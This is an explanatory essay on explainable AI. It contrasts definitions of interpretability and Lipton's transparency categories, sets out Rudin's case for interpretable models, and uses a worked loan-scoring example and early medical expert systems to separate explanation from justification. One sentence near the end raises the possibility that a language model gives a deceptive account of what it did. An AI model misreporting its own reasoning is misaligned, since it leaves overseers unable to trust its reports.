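# Interpretability and justification in explainable AI: how to define them and how to test them

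## What it means to interpret a machine learning model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a particular output. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2018) loosely describes the aim as revealing the causes behind a system's decisions. In this literature, "decision" covers labelling a photograph as well as refusing credit. Miller also treats XAI as a problem about people as much as about software, because someone has to make sense of the explanation.

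Most systems that raise the problem are trained models. A model is a mathematical function that takes numbers describing a case and returns a prediction. Programmers write every rule in an older, rule-based program, but in machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), the makers specify only how the system learns. In supervised learning, the dominant kind, they collect past cases together with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the outputs match those answers as closely as it can get them. The function with its final weights is the trained model. Nobody chose the weights one by one, and the people who ran the training may not know why they work.

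A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow, usually because they are too complex but sometimes because they are hidden. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe functions whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values. The standard example is the deep neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple units. Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists can have every parameter of such a network and still not understand it, because the units interact in too many ways for anyone to match their activity to features people recognise in the data.

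Even a simple model can be a black box if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the owner published it.

Many systems need no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting mail by postal code. People accept such a system when its mistakes have minor consequences or when long use has shown that it works. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation is needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from the system. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) retells a medical case that shows what can go wrong. Researchers trained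 a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it gave patients who also had asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost that treatment. Because the predictions fitted the records, checking them against more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, and someone had to see what the model was relying on.

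### A loan model

A small invented example makes the rival ideas about interpretability easier to try out. A bank scores loan applications with this formula:

Score = 3 × income in tens of thousands of euros − 4 × missed payments in the past year + 2 × years in the present job − 2 if the applicant lives in District D

The bank approves scores of 8 or more. One applicant earns 30,000 euros, missed one payment in the past year, has spent two years in her current job and lives in District D.

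| Input | Her figure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 euros | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −4 × 1 = −4 |
| Years in present job | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Lives in District D | yes | −2 |
| Total | | 7 |

She scores 7, one point short, and the bank refuses the loan.

Rudin would class this as a scoring system, which is a sparse linear model (a weighted sum of inputs with few terms) whose weights are whole numbers. Scoring systems are older than machine learning. A criminologist designed one for parole decisions in 1928, and physicians have since developed hundreds. Real credit models are larger than the bank's but often similar in form. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, a standard linear method, and Lipton notes that the company cites interpretability as a reason.

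The formula is enough to work out what produced the refusal, but not whether an address should count against anyone. Answering that second question requires a justification, which is an account of why a decision is a good one and need not describe how the model reached it.

### Three definitions of interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as a system's ability to explain itself, or be presented, to people in terms they understand. On this definition, interpretability belongs to the system together with whatever it can present. They also distinguish global interpretability, which is knowing the general patterns in a model, from local interpretability, which is knowing the reasons for one decision. Their example of local interpretability is knowing why a loan application was rejected.

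Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, call a system interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human". People can gain this understanding by inspecting the system or through an explanation it produces. Under this definition, interpretability is a property of the system's operations, and the wording suggests that a system is either interpretable or not.

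Miller credits his definition to Biran and Cotton, but it differs from theirs in both wording and meaning. He defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Interpretability in this sense can vary between observers, and a person might understand the cause of one decision while knowing little about the rest of the system.

Suppose the bank keeps its formula secret and sends the applicant a one-line refusal letter. Under Biran and Cotton's definition, the loan model is interpretable because a human, the bank's analyst, can understand its operations. Under Miller's, interpretability is high for the analyst but close to zero for the applicant, who cannot find out about the one missing point. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's, the answer depends on whether the bank's software could show her the score in a form she can read. All three definitions are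 reasonable, and someone who says "the model is interpretable" could mean any of them.

Miller defines interpretability, in slightly plainer words, as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a model's decision. This definition is the most useful one for judging an account of a particular decision, because we have to specify who should be able to understand it. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why the model made that decision. It is one of several ways to gain that understanding, and reading the model's formula is another.

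Researchers still disagree about how "interpretable" and "explainable" are related. In *GFGE*, which proposes a single scheme for describing all explanation methods, Zhong (2026) identifies three camps in the literature. The first holds that an interpretable model is therefore explainable, the second that an explainable model is therefore interpretable, and the third uses the two words as synonyms. Miller is in the third camp, and Beisbart and Räz also find it more natural to equate the two words. Zhong prefers to distinguish them, using "interpretability" for what an observer can make out and "explainability" for the capacity to construct and communicate an account.

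Rudin uses "explanation" much more narrowly, to mean a second model built to imitate a black box. For her, an "explainable" model is close to the opposite of an interpretable one, which can confuse readers who have read Miller first.

The philosopher Krishnan, whom Beisbart and Räz discuss, argues that researchers could pursue the goals that interpretability is meant to serve, such as finding bias, without mentioning interpretability at all. Beisbart and Räz consider this too hasty and suggest that interpretability might be useful for many purposes, as money is in daily life.

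### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton took the confusion as evidence that "interpretability" refers to several different things, which he sorted into two main categories. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc explanations are produced after training and don't make the model itself simpler. He divided transparency further into simulatability (of the whole model), decomposability (of its parts) and algorithmic transparency (of the procedure that trained it).

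**Simulatability** means that a person can work through a model's calculation in reasonable time. The loan model easily qualifies, since anyone with the formula and the applicant's four figures can reproduce the 7 by hand. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is vague, but human patience is limited, so the range of reasonable times is fairly narrow. He also notes that a large model can take little time to work through for a single case. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, might contain 4,000 questions but need only twelve for any single applicant. A person could then check one decision without being able to take in the whole tree. The loan model uses every term for every application, so checking one decision means working through the whole model.

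**Decomposability** requires each input, weight and step to have a meaning a person can understand. The loan model does fairly well here too. A missed payment takes off 4 points, the same number that two years in a job add. If a lender replaced missed payments with an unexplained "behaviour index", the model would lose this property, though the score would be just as easy to calculate.

Lipton warns that readable weights can mislead, because they can change with the choice of the other inputs. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, if the bank added existing debt to the formula and retrained it, the −2 for District D might shrink to zero or change sign. So we can read from the −2 exactly how the address affects the score, but we learn very little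 about how living in District D relates to repaying loans.

**Algorithmic transparency** is about the training procedure. For ordinary linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges on a single best solution. Nobody could offer such a guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. The loan model's formula does not settle the matter either way, because the weights could have come from several places. A manager might have made them up. An analyst might have fitted a logistic regression and rounded the results, which according to Rudin tends to give inaccurate models. Or the analyst might have used an algorithm that searches over whole-number weights directly, for example all those between −10 and 10, and minimises

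average prediction error + λ × number of non-zero weights

where λ sets how much error the analyst will accept to be rid of one more term. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, solves this problem exactly or nearly so for a moderate number of inputs. Two banks could use identical formulas and differ completely in how much anyone can know about where the numbers came from.

Post-hoc explanation sets all of that aside and extracts useful information from the finished model. Lipton lists text, visualisation, local explanations and explanation by example, and the bank could offer any of them. It could tell the applicant in writing that her missed payment counted against her, show her four contributions as a bar chart, or show her earlier applicants with similar figures whom it also refused. For a local explanation, it could use LIME, which fits a small linear model to a system's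 outputs for cases near the one being explained. At best, LIME would recover the bank's own four weights, because the loan score is already linear. The method is more useful for a neural network, because reading the network's weights would not explain its outputs.

Post-hoc explanation is attractive because it doesn't reduce predictive accuracy. Lipton observes that humans are interpretable only in this sense. People give reasons for what they did, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the act. He worries that post-hoc explanations can mislead. In one system he describes, researchers trained a second model on human players' statements to explain a game-playing program's strategy. Such explanations may sound right without describing what the program does. A developer who tunes explanations until users like them could end up, on purpose or by accident,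 with ones that are plausible but misleading.

### The dispute over simple models

Lipton argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, because any of them can grow beyond what a person can follow. If the bank's formula had 4,000 terms, it would still be linear, but nobody would check a refusal by hand. A compact neural network could be more transparent than that formula.

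Lipton argues that deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, which at least means something to people. To match their accuracy, linear models often need heavily engineered inputs, and so lose decomposability. In his own work on clinical time series, linear models approached the performance of neural networks only with such inputs.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against explaining black-box models used for high-stakes decisions. She argues that people should instead build models that are interpretable from the start. Her argument concerns both explanations and accuracy.

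Rudin argues that if an explanation model imitated a black box perfectly, people could use it instead and would not need the black box. Any separate explanation model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are still wrong. It can also match the original's outputs while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

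This seems right about imitation models but too strong about explanations in general. The statement "With no missed payment you would have scored 11 and got the loan" is true of the loan model without imitating it. Rudin objects to such statements, known as counterfactual explanations, on different grounds. They can leave people unable to combine the model's output with facts that were not in its input. For example, a loan officer who knew that the applicant was about to be promoted would not learn from the statement how far to adjust the applicant's score. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may also differ from one person to the next.

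Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main example is a rule list that an algorithm, CORELS, learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Using so many factors also makes data entry errors more likely. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. At the same rate, about 4% of forms for the loan model, which has four entries, would contain one.

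Rudin also cites a 2018 FICO competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one of them won a prize. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped much more, because the team could find mistakes in the data, correct them and train again.

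Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results elsewhere. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose accuracy falls within some small margin of the best. Many quite different models often fit limited data about equally well, so this set can be large, and a large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can understand. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and it depends on the size of the set, which differs from problem to problem. Even if a simple model exists, people may not be able to find it, because the search is computationally hard and takes time and expertise in the subject. She considers the effort worthwhile when a mistake could put someone in prison.

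Lipton and Rudin disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it useful to someone or true to what is known about the subject, and she expects those constraints to vary by field. She does not claim that all linear models are interpretable. For tabular data, the constraint is usually sparsity, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The bank's four-term formula meets both Rudin's and Lipton's criteria, while a formula with 4,000 terms meets neither.

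The main disagreement is over how often a good simple model exists. Rudin's strongest claim covers structured data whose inputs already mean something, such as age, debt or number of arrests, and the evidence there is good. A lender who says that only a black box can score loans should have to show it. Rudin proposes a similar policy, which would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes uses where an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least require reports of how well the interpretable alternatives perform.

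Lipton's clinical time series do not come with ready-made meaningful inputs, and neither do images or text. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or a patch of feathers, with stored examples. These comparisons are the actual computation, and the networks are about as accurate as those they replace. In 2018, her argument did not cover text.

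### Language models built to be interpretable

Researchers have since tried to fill that gap, and Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey their attempts in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing one directly changes the output.

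Many models designed to be interpretable lose some performance. A concept bottleneck, for instance, forces a model to predict using only a list of named concepts, so it may lose useful information that the list does not cover. Engineers can add a side channel for the missing information, which improves performance but leaves part of the prediction unexplained. Weight-sparse transformers, in which training drives most of the connections in a language model to zero, yield compact circuits that researchers can study, but they run inefficiently on current hardware and lose some capability. As of April 2026, researchers had tested most designs only at small or moderate scale. Gao and colleagues add that the field has no agreed measure of success, and that sparsity does not guarantee that the remaining parts will be meaningful to people.

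The largest test of the idea so far came in August 2026 from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The team first assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, with names and descriptions, and labelled the training text with them. They then placed a concept module just before the model's output layer. For any candidate next word y, the model's score is

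score(y) = sum of the contributions of all concepts to y + remainder(y)

where the remainder is whatever no concept accounts for. The sum is exact. Somebody who wants to know why a word came up can list the concepts that contributed most, and can turn a concept up or down and watch the output change.

Steerling-8B also learned to write by filling in blanked-out words, so its training inputs contained gaps. Blanking an input word and measuring the change in the score is therefore a fair test of how much the word mattered. The same test can be misleading for an ordinary model, which may never have been trained on inputs with gaps, because the score may change only because the gap is unfamiliar.

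Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because Steerling-8B differs from those models in both computing power and interpretability constraints, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints. Smaller experiments provide better evidence. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the module reduced performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. The measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. This is strong evidence against the view that interpretability must reduce performance more as models become more capable, at least for this design and over this range.

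The equation for Steerling-8B has the same form as the bank's formula, a sum of named contributions. But the bank's formula has four terms, no remainder, and inputs that are facts the applicant can check, while Steerling-8B has tens of thousands of terms, a remainder, and inputs that are concept activations computed by a large neural network. In Lipton's terms, the last step of the model is decomposable, but the model as a whole is not simulatable. Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability relative to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and say that they do not claim the entire model is human-understandable.

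Even the last step depends on whether the concept names mean what they appear to mean. The team gave nine people lists of words statistically associated with 100 of the concepts and asked them what the words had in common. In 55% of 303 responses, the person found a recognisable concept; in 27% the result was borderline, and in 17% the words seemed incoherent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people who did not know where the names came from rated the library's own names at 3.98 on a five-point scale and names written by other people at 3.50.

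Those are decent results for the library but weaker evidence about the model, because the word lists come from the training text, not from inside Steerling-8B. In the paper's example, a concept labeled "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender, so the label would mislead even though the sum was exact. The team checks labels against the model itself mainly by using another language model as judge.

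Rudin's claim now has some support where it looked weakest, though in a less demanding sense of "interpretable" than her original one. The bank's applicant can check all the reasoning behind her refusal by hand, whereas a user of Steerling-8B can get exact answers to only a few well-defined questions about an output and has to take the names of the concepts partly on trust.

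## Telling a justification from an explanation

The bank's applicant can see that her address lowered her score by two points and still not know why an address should count. Researchers ran into this problem before machine learning became dominant, in medical programs for which people had written every rule.

### The Digitalis Advisor

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) describes his work on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that Pauker, Silverman and Gorry had built at MIT to help physicians prescribe the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much is poisonous, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. The Advisor took facts about the patient as input and lowered the dose if the patient had a condition that raises sensitivity, such as high blood calcium.

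A physician could ask how the program handled calcium, and a routine would translate the relevant code into English. If the calcium level was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added "hypercalcemia" to its list of reasons for the reduction. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.00. Because the routine worked from the code, its output always matched the program. When programmers write the explanatory text separately, they can change the code and forget to update the text.

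But the physician did not learn why calcium matters. Calcium and digitalis both increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. That can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm, so digitalis is riskier for a patient whose calcium is already high. The program contained none of this, and its list of "reasons" held only the names of conditions. If the physician typed "why?" when the program asked for the calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium.

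The knowledge was missing because the program could run without it. A programmer needs to know about automaticity to decide what code to write, but the computer needs only the resulting instructions. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. A better translation from code to English could not have supplied the missing knowledge, because the code did not contain it.

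The translations also included details that physicians did not need. To explain how it had handled a patient's thyroid disease, the program listed the step that set a factor of 0.67, along with several that moved the disease from one internal list to another. Those moves were record-keeping and had no medical meaning.

Swartout later thought that thyroid function and advanced age should not have been on the Advisor's list of sensitivities. They tend to weaken the kidneys, which slows the removal of the drug, but they do not make the patient more sensitive to it. A lower dose might still be right for these patients. A physician reading the translated code was unlikely to spot the mistake, because the code contained the label "sensitivity" without any argument for it.

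In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the Advisor and ask him their questions aloud. He answered them himself and recorded the sessions. Some users asked about method. One wanted to know how the program calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, which seemed low. The Advisor could answer these questions. Other users wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The Advisor could not have given that answer. Users also asked what words meant, such as whether "stable" kidney function included kidneys that were abnormal but not changing. The trials were informal and Swartout did no formal analysis, so they show that medical users ask for justifications but not how often.

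### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the dosing program from medical knowledge and record why it wrote each part. His system, XPLAIN, has five components.

- **The domain model** holds facts about causes. It includes the facts that increased calcium causes increased automaticity, that increased digitalis does too, and that increased automaticity can bring on ventricular fibrillation.
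- **The domain principles** are general methods for acting on such facts. One of them is for anticipating drug toxicity. It applies to any finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug also causes, and its method is to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding and otherwise to maintain it.
- **The writer** is an automatic programmer. It starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and splits it into smaller goals. When it reaches "anticipate toxicity", it searches the domain model for findings that fit the principle. High calcium fits and so does low potassium, so it writes a check for each. It continues until only basic operations remain, such as multiplying two numbers.
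- **The refinement structure** is the tree of goals that the writer leaves behind.
- **The English generator** answers questions from that tree.

Suppose a physician asks why the program wants to know the potassium level. The generator finds the current step in the tree and prints the goal above it, which is anticipating toxicity. It then prints the medical rationale that low potassium and more digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause fibrillation. Finally, it prints the method, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks about calcium, the generator gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium. XPLAIN also marks record-keeping steps so that the generator can leave them out. Swartout attributes the improvement to the stored reasons, since his routines for producing English were much like the old ones.

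These reasons came from medical knowledge that people supplied, not from the old Advisor, and the writer produced new code from that knowledge. XPLAIN's answers therefore reliably cite the facts that put a step into the program. But if someone had entered a false medical claim in the domain model, XPLAIN would have written a bad rule and justified it just as fluently. Its sample answers also give a reason for lowering the dose but none for any particular amount. Swartout reports no trial of the new answers with physicians.

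In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) found the same gap in MYCIN, a program that advised on infections, when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, and the rule makes sense only if blackened teeth are worth avoiding. MYCIN contained neither the chemical nor the social part of this justification. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they too often could not, or offered slow and tentative rationalisations.

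MYCIN also did some things for no medical reason. When several rules applied to the same question, it tried them in the order people had entered them. A student who asked why the program had considered one hypothesis before another might get a true answer based on the rule numbers but learn nothing about medicine.

### Four cases

The modern distinction comes from Miller, who follows Biran and Cotton in holding that a justification need not describe how the system reached its decision. The two can overlap, since the same fact may have caused a decision and also support it. But an explanation is wrong if the factor it names played no part in the decision, whereas a justification fails if the factor is not a good reason for it.

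People use "why" to ask for both justifications and explanations. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who separates "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics, without anyone intending it, while ball bearings are spherical because designers wanted them to roll. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) make a similar distinction in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, where a justification refers to a purpose and not to a mechanism. A self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian might output the justification that stopping was lawful and safe, without describing how its software turned camera images into braking.

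In the loan model, the applicant scored 7 and needed 8. We can test whether a fact contributed to her refusal by changing only that fact and recalculating the score. But we need a standard to decide whether the fact is a good reason to refuse her. Suppose the standard is that the bank should refuse applicants who are unlikely to repay, but should not penalize any applicant for facts unrelated to their own conduct or means.

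| Reason offered for the refusal | Her score if this fact changes | Did it contribute? | Is it a good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She missed a payment | 11 | yes | yes |
| She lives in District D | 9 | yes | doubtful |
| She already has large debts | 7 | no | yes |
| She applied on a Friday | 7 | no | no |

The missed payment is the easy case. It made the difference between refusal and approval, and failing to pay one debt on time is evidence about whether someone will pay the next. "We refused you because you missed a payment" is therefore both an explanation and, by this standard, a justification, though we could still argue about whether one missed payment should count for four points.

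**The district** contributed just as surely, because without the deduction she would have scored 9. The explanation is true but weak as a justification, because the deduction penalises her for her neighbours' record, and her address may stand in for something the bank must not consider, such as ethnicity. If people in District D do repay less often, the address is useful for prediction, but we would still have to ask whether the bank may use it.

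**Existing debt** shows the difference between a justification and an explanation most clearly. Suppose she owes 40,000 euros. A careful lender might well refuse her for that, but the formula has no term for debt, so her score would still be 7 if she owed nothing. Even if her debts made her miss the payment, the model scored the missed payment, not the debts. A loan officer could honestly tell her, "The model did not consider your debts, but they are a good reason to refuse you." If the officer wrote "We refused you because of your debts", the letter would be false even if the refusal was sensible.

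The law can require a decision-maker to state the true cause of a decision even when a better reason is available. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American standards institute NIST, quotes the American rule on credit refusals. A lender must give its principal reasons and accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored", so the letter about debt would break the rule.

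Miller notes that when an explanation is meant to win someone's trust, a less likely explanation may work better than the true one if it is more convincing. A bank might send such an explanation to an applicant who wants to understand its decision, because the bank may mainly want her to accept it.

The Friday application fails on both counts. Few lenders would write that, but many write things like "Our system processed your application in line with our policies." That sentence may be true, but it identifies neither a cause of the refusal nor a reason for it.

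### Other uses of the word

In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) use "justification" differently from Miller. They write that in computer science, a system is interpretable if someone can formally establish that its outputs are logically or statistically correct or optimal. They call this kind of formal interpretation a justification, and it may be meaningful only to computer scientists.

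On this usage, the bank's analyst could justify the loan model by proving that no other whole-number weights give a lower total of error and penalty on the bank's past loans. The applicant could accept the proof and still object to the −2 for District D, because the total measures only prediction errors and the number of terms, not which facts a lender may fairly use. The proof is also about the whole formula, while the applicant is asking about one refusal.

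In the same glossary, Mueller and colleagues also describe a justification as an argument about why a particular decision was made, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "explanation". They acknowledge that the distinction "is not always clear". In their view, the earliest expert systems should not have claimed to give explanations, because those systems only put rules into words. They also warn that justifications can focus more on single actions than on how the system works overall, and more on persuading people than on informing them.

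For Broniatowski, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning for a decision-maker and justifies the mechanism by appeal to the system's purpose. One of his examples is a program that sorts job applicants by merit. We would explain why it rejected a candidate by describing how it compared her qualifications with those of borderline candidates in its training data. We would judge whether it is a good program by asking whether it serves the purpose of the interviews, which it does not if it sorts people by age or race.

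In that example, the interpretation serves as a justification in Miller's sense, but in another of Broniatowski's examples it does not. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. This interpretation advises the driver what to do next but does not justify the light's coming on. The two writers' terms conflict more seriously over "interpretability", which Miller uses for understanding what caused a decision and Broniatowski would call explanation. A lender that promised "interpretable decisions" could be promising to tell a rejected applicant what caused the rejection, or only what it means for her in practice.

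Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, but notes that he mostly means making something clear rather than showing that it is right. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017) is about helping people without training in machine learning justify their own trust in a prediction. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI*, machine learning researchers also gave "explanation" a new use, although the word already had fairly well-defined meanings in law, philosophy and the social sciences.

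Miller's usage is the most helpful here because it separates two questions that need different evidence. In a technical report, "justified" may still mean that the decision was right, that the model is optimal, or that users have grounds to trust it, so readers should check which meaning is intended.

### Learned models keep no record of reasons

In XPLAIN, explanation and justification are nearly the same. The fact that calcium and digitalis share a dangerous effect is a good reason for lowering the dose, and it is also part of why the program includes that step. If somebody corrected an error in the domain model and ran the writer again, the dosing rule would change too.

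The weights of a learned model come about differently. Suppose the bank's analyst used an algorithm to find the formula. The −2 for District D is there because, together with the other weights, it kept errors low on past loans. A complete training log would show which cases were used and how the weights changed, but it would contain no argument about why people in District D fail to repay. Similarly, a cook could arrive at the cake recipe by baking thousands of cakes and keeping whatever worked. There might be a good reason to include baking powder, but the cook would not have chosen it for that reason.

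People do make some of the decisions behind a learned model, and they can write down their reasons. Someone at the bank chose which inputs to collect, how heavily to penalise extra terms, and where to set the threshold of 8. An assessor can reasonably ask for those reasons. An answer such as "We included the address because the data file had a column for it" would suggest that the bank had no good reason to use the address.

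Someone has to look for a reason for the weights themselves afterwards. A credit analyst might point out that the main employer in District D has closed. This may be true, and may even explain the correlation. But if it turned out to be false, the weight would still be −2, because the model never depended on it. The analyst has offered a possible justification for the weight, but may easily present it, in good faith, as the basis for the model's weight.

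The two claims clearly differ, but one sentence can make either or both. This also happens outside machine learning. Clancey's physicians had no record of the reasons for some of their own rules, and the reasons they gave when he asked may have been found afterwards.

### Can beliefs and desires justify a decision?

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people can often assess an automated decision with far less than a full account of the model. He is responding to critics, including Rudin, who fault post-hoc explanations for being incomplete or for not matching the model's real calculation. His argument covers only explanations meant to help someone assess whether a decision is justified, and it mainly concerns neural networks trained by supervised learning.

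Zerilli begins with how people account for their own decisions. Suppose a town council bans buildings above a certain height. Reporting that its members wanted to protect local recreation areas and believed the ban was necessary to do so is much more useful than scanning their brains at crucial moments before the vote. That belief and desire are usually enough for a resident to judge whether the ban was sensible. Other things being equal, he sees no reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard than the person it replaces, since a brain is at least as hard to follow in detail as a neural network.

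To extend this to machines, Zerilli uses another of Dennett's ideas, the intentional stance. This means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires if that makes its behaviour easier to predict. It is far easier to predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by tracing the current through its circuits. Zerilli needs machines to have only something that plays the same part as beliefs in predicting their behaviour, and he does not hold that they literally have beliefs.

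In a network that scores prisoners for parole, the "beliefs" are the facts in its inputs and the generalisations it has learned, and the "desire" is to assign a risk score. The generalisations are difficult to identify, and Zerilli thinks that much post-hoc explanation is an attempt to do so. His clearest example is an image classifier that researchers trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. In Zerilli's terms, the network believed that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow is not a property of wolves can reject that reason without learning anything more about the network.

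Such an explanation must be short enough to understand, and it must track the system's behaviour well enough that people can use it to predict outputs for new inputs much better than chance. Zerilli suggests that these predictions should be at least as accurate as those we could make from the reasons that human officials give. He adds that these explanations only "purport to justify" a decision, and someone who knows about sentencing or lending still has to judge whether the belief is reasonable.

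For the loan model, an explanation of this kind might be: "The system believes that people in District D are less likely to repay, and it aims to approve only people who will." A regulator could start an inquiry based on that sentence, and Zerilli is right that the regulator would not need to know the other three weights first.

The main objection is that an explanation can meet both conditions and still be untrue of the model. Zerilli discusses a version of this objection with an example similar to Rudin's point about COMPAS, in which a parole model uses factors that correlate with race, but not race itself. He concedes that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but says it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect a real correlation.

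An explanation of a model can predict its behavior well and still be false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 loan applicants live in District D, and that 90 of those 100 belong to an ethnic minority, as do 45 of the 900 who live elsewhere. Someone explains the model by saying, "It takes two points from members of the minority." This correctly predicts whether an applicant loses the two points for 90 people in the district and 855 outside it, or 945 of the 1,000. Yet the explanation is false, because the formula deducts the points for living in District D and contains no term for ethnicity.

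The false explanation does reveal something important, because members of the minority lose those two points far more often than other applicants. But a bank that believed it would look for an input that does not exist, when the remedy is to remove the address. It would also mislead the 45 minority applicants who live elsewhere and lost nothing. Changing an applicant's ethnicity while holding her address fixed would expose the error. Predicting ordinary cases is therefore too weak a test of an explanation. Zerilli's own argument seems to need a stronger one, because he says we must know that the factors cited were "in fact operative" to call an action justified, and he relies on prediction to establish this.

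He admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives, so "no worse than a human official" is not a definite standard. Machines are also much easier to test, so it seems fair to demand more evidence that a machine's stated reasons are faithful. The bank can run a thousand altered applications through its formula in seconds, but no councillor could vote a thousand times on slightly different bans.

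An explanation can be true but incomplete, and this matters more for clearing a decision than for condemning one. One bad reason that really contributed can be enough to condemn a decision, as in the snow example. To clear a decision, an assessor needs to know that no worse reason was also decisive. "She missed a payment" is a true and short explanation of the loan model's refusal, and it is a good reason. But an assessor who heard only that might approve the refusal and never learn that the applicant would have got the loan at a different address. Zerilli's most persuasive examples are of decisions condemned for a bad reason. Besides the snow, he imagines a tool that links high criminality with Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing.

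Zerilli accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. Engineers need them to repair a malfunction, and assessors need them when a correlation makes no sense, as with the pneumonia model. "The system believes that asthma protects against pneumonia" is a fair summary of that model, but a physician cannot judge its recommendation without knowing how doctors had treated the asthmatic patients. When nobody knows why a correlation holds, even a full description of the model may not be enough to tell whether its decision was justified.

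He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can take their "reasons" to be in good faith. This assumption is safe for a credit score, but much less safe for a language model that writes its own account of what it did.

### Questions for classifying an account

An evaluator who receives an account of a decision can sort out what it claims by asking:

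1. **What is it about?** It may concern this decision, the whole model, or the user's grounds for trusting the model. A proof that the weights are optimal concerns the whole model.
2. **Does it name something that contributed to this output?** If so, it is an explanation, and it is false if the model did not use that factor. Changing the factor alone is the first thing to try.
3. **Does it claim that the decision was right, and by what standard?** If so, it is a justification, and the evaluator needs to see the standard, whether that is a law, a lending policy or medical knowledge.
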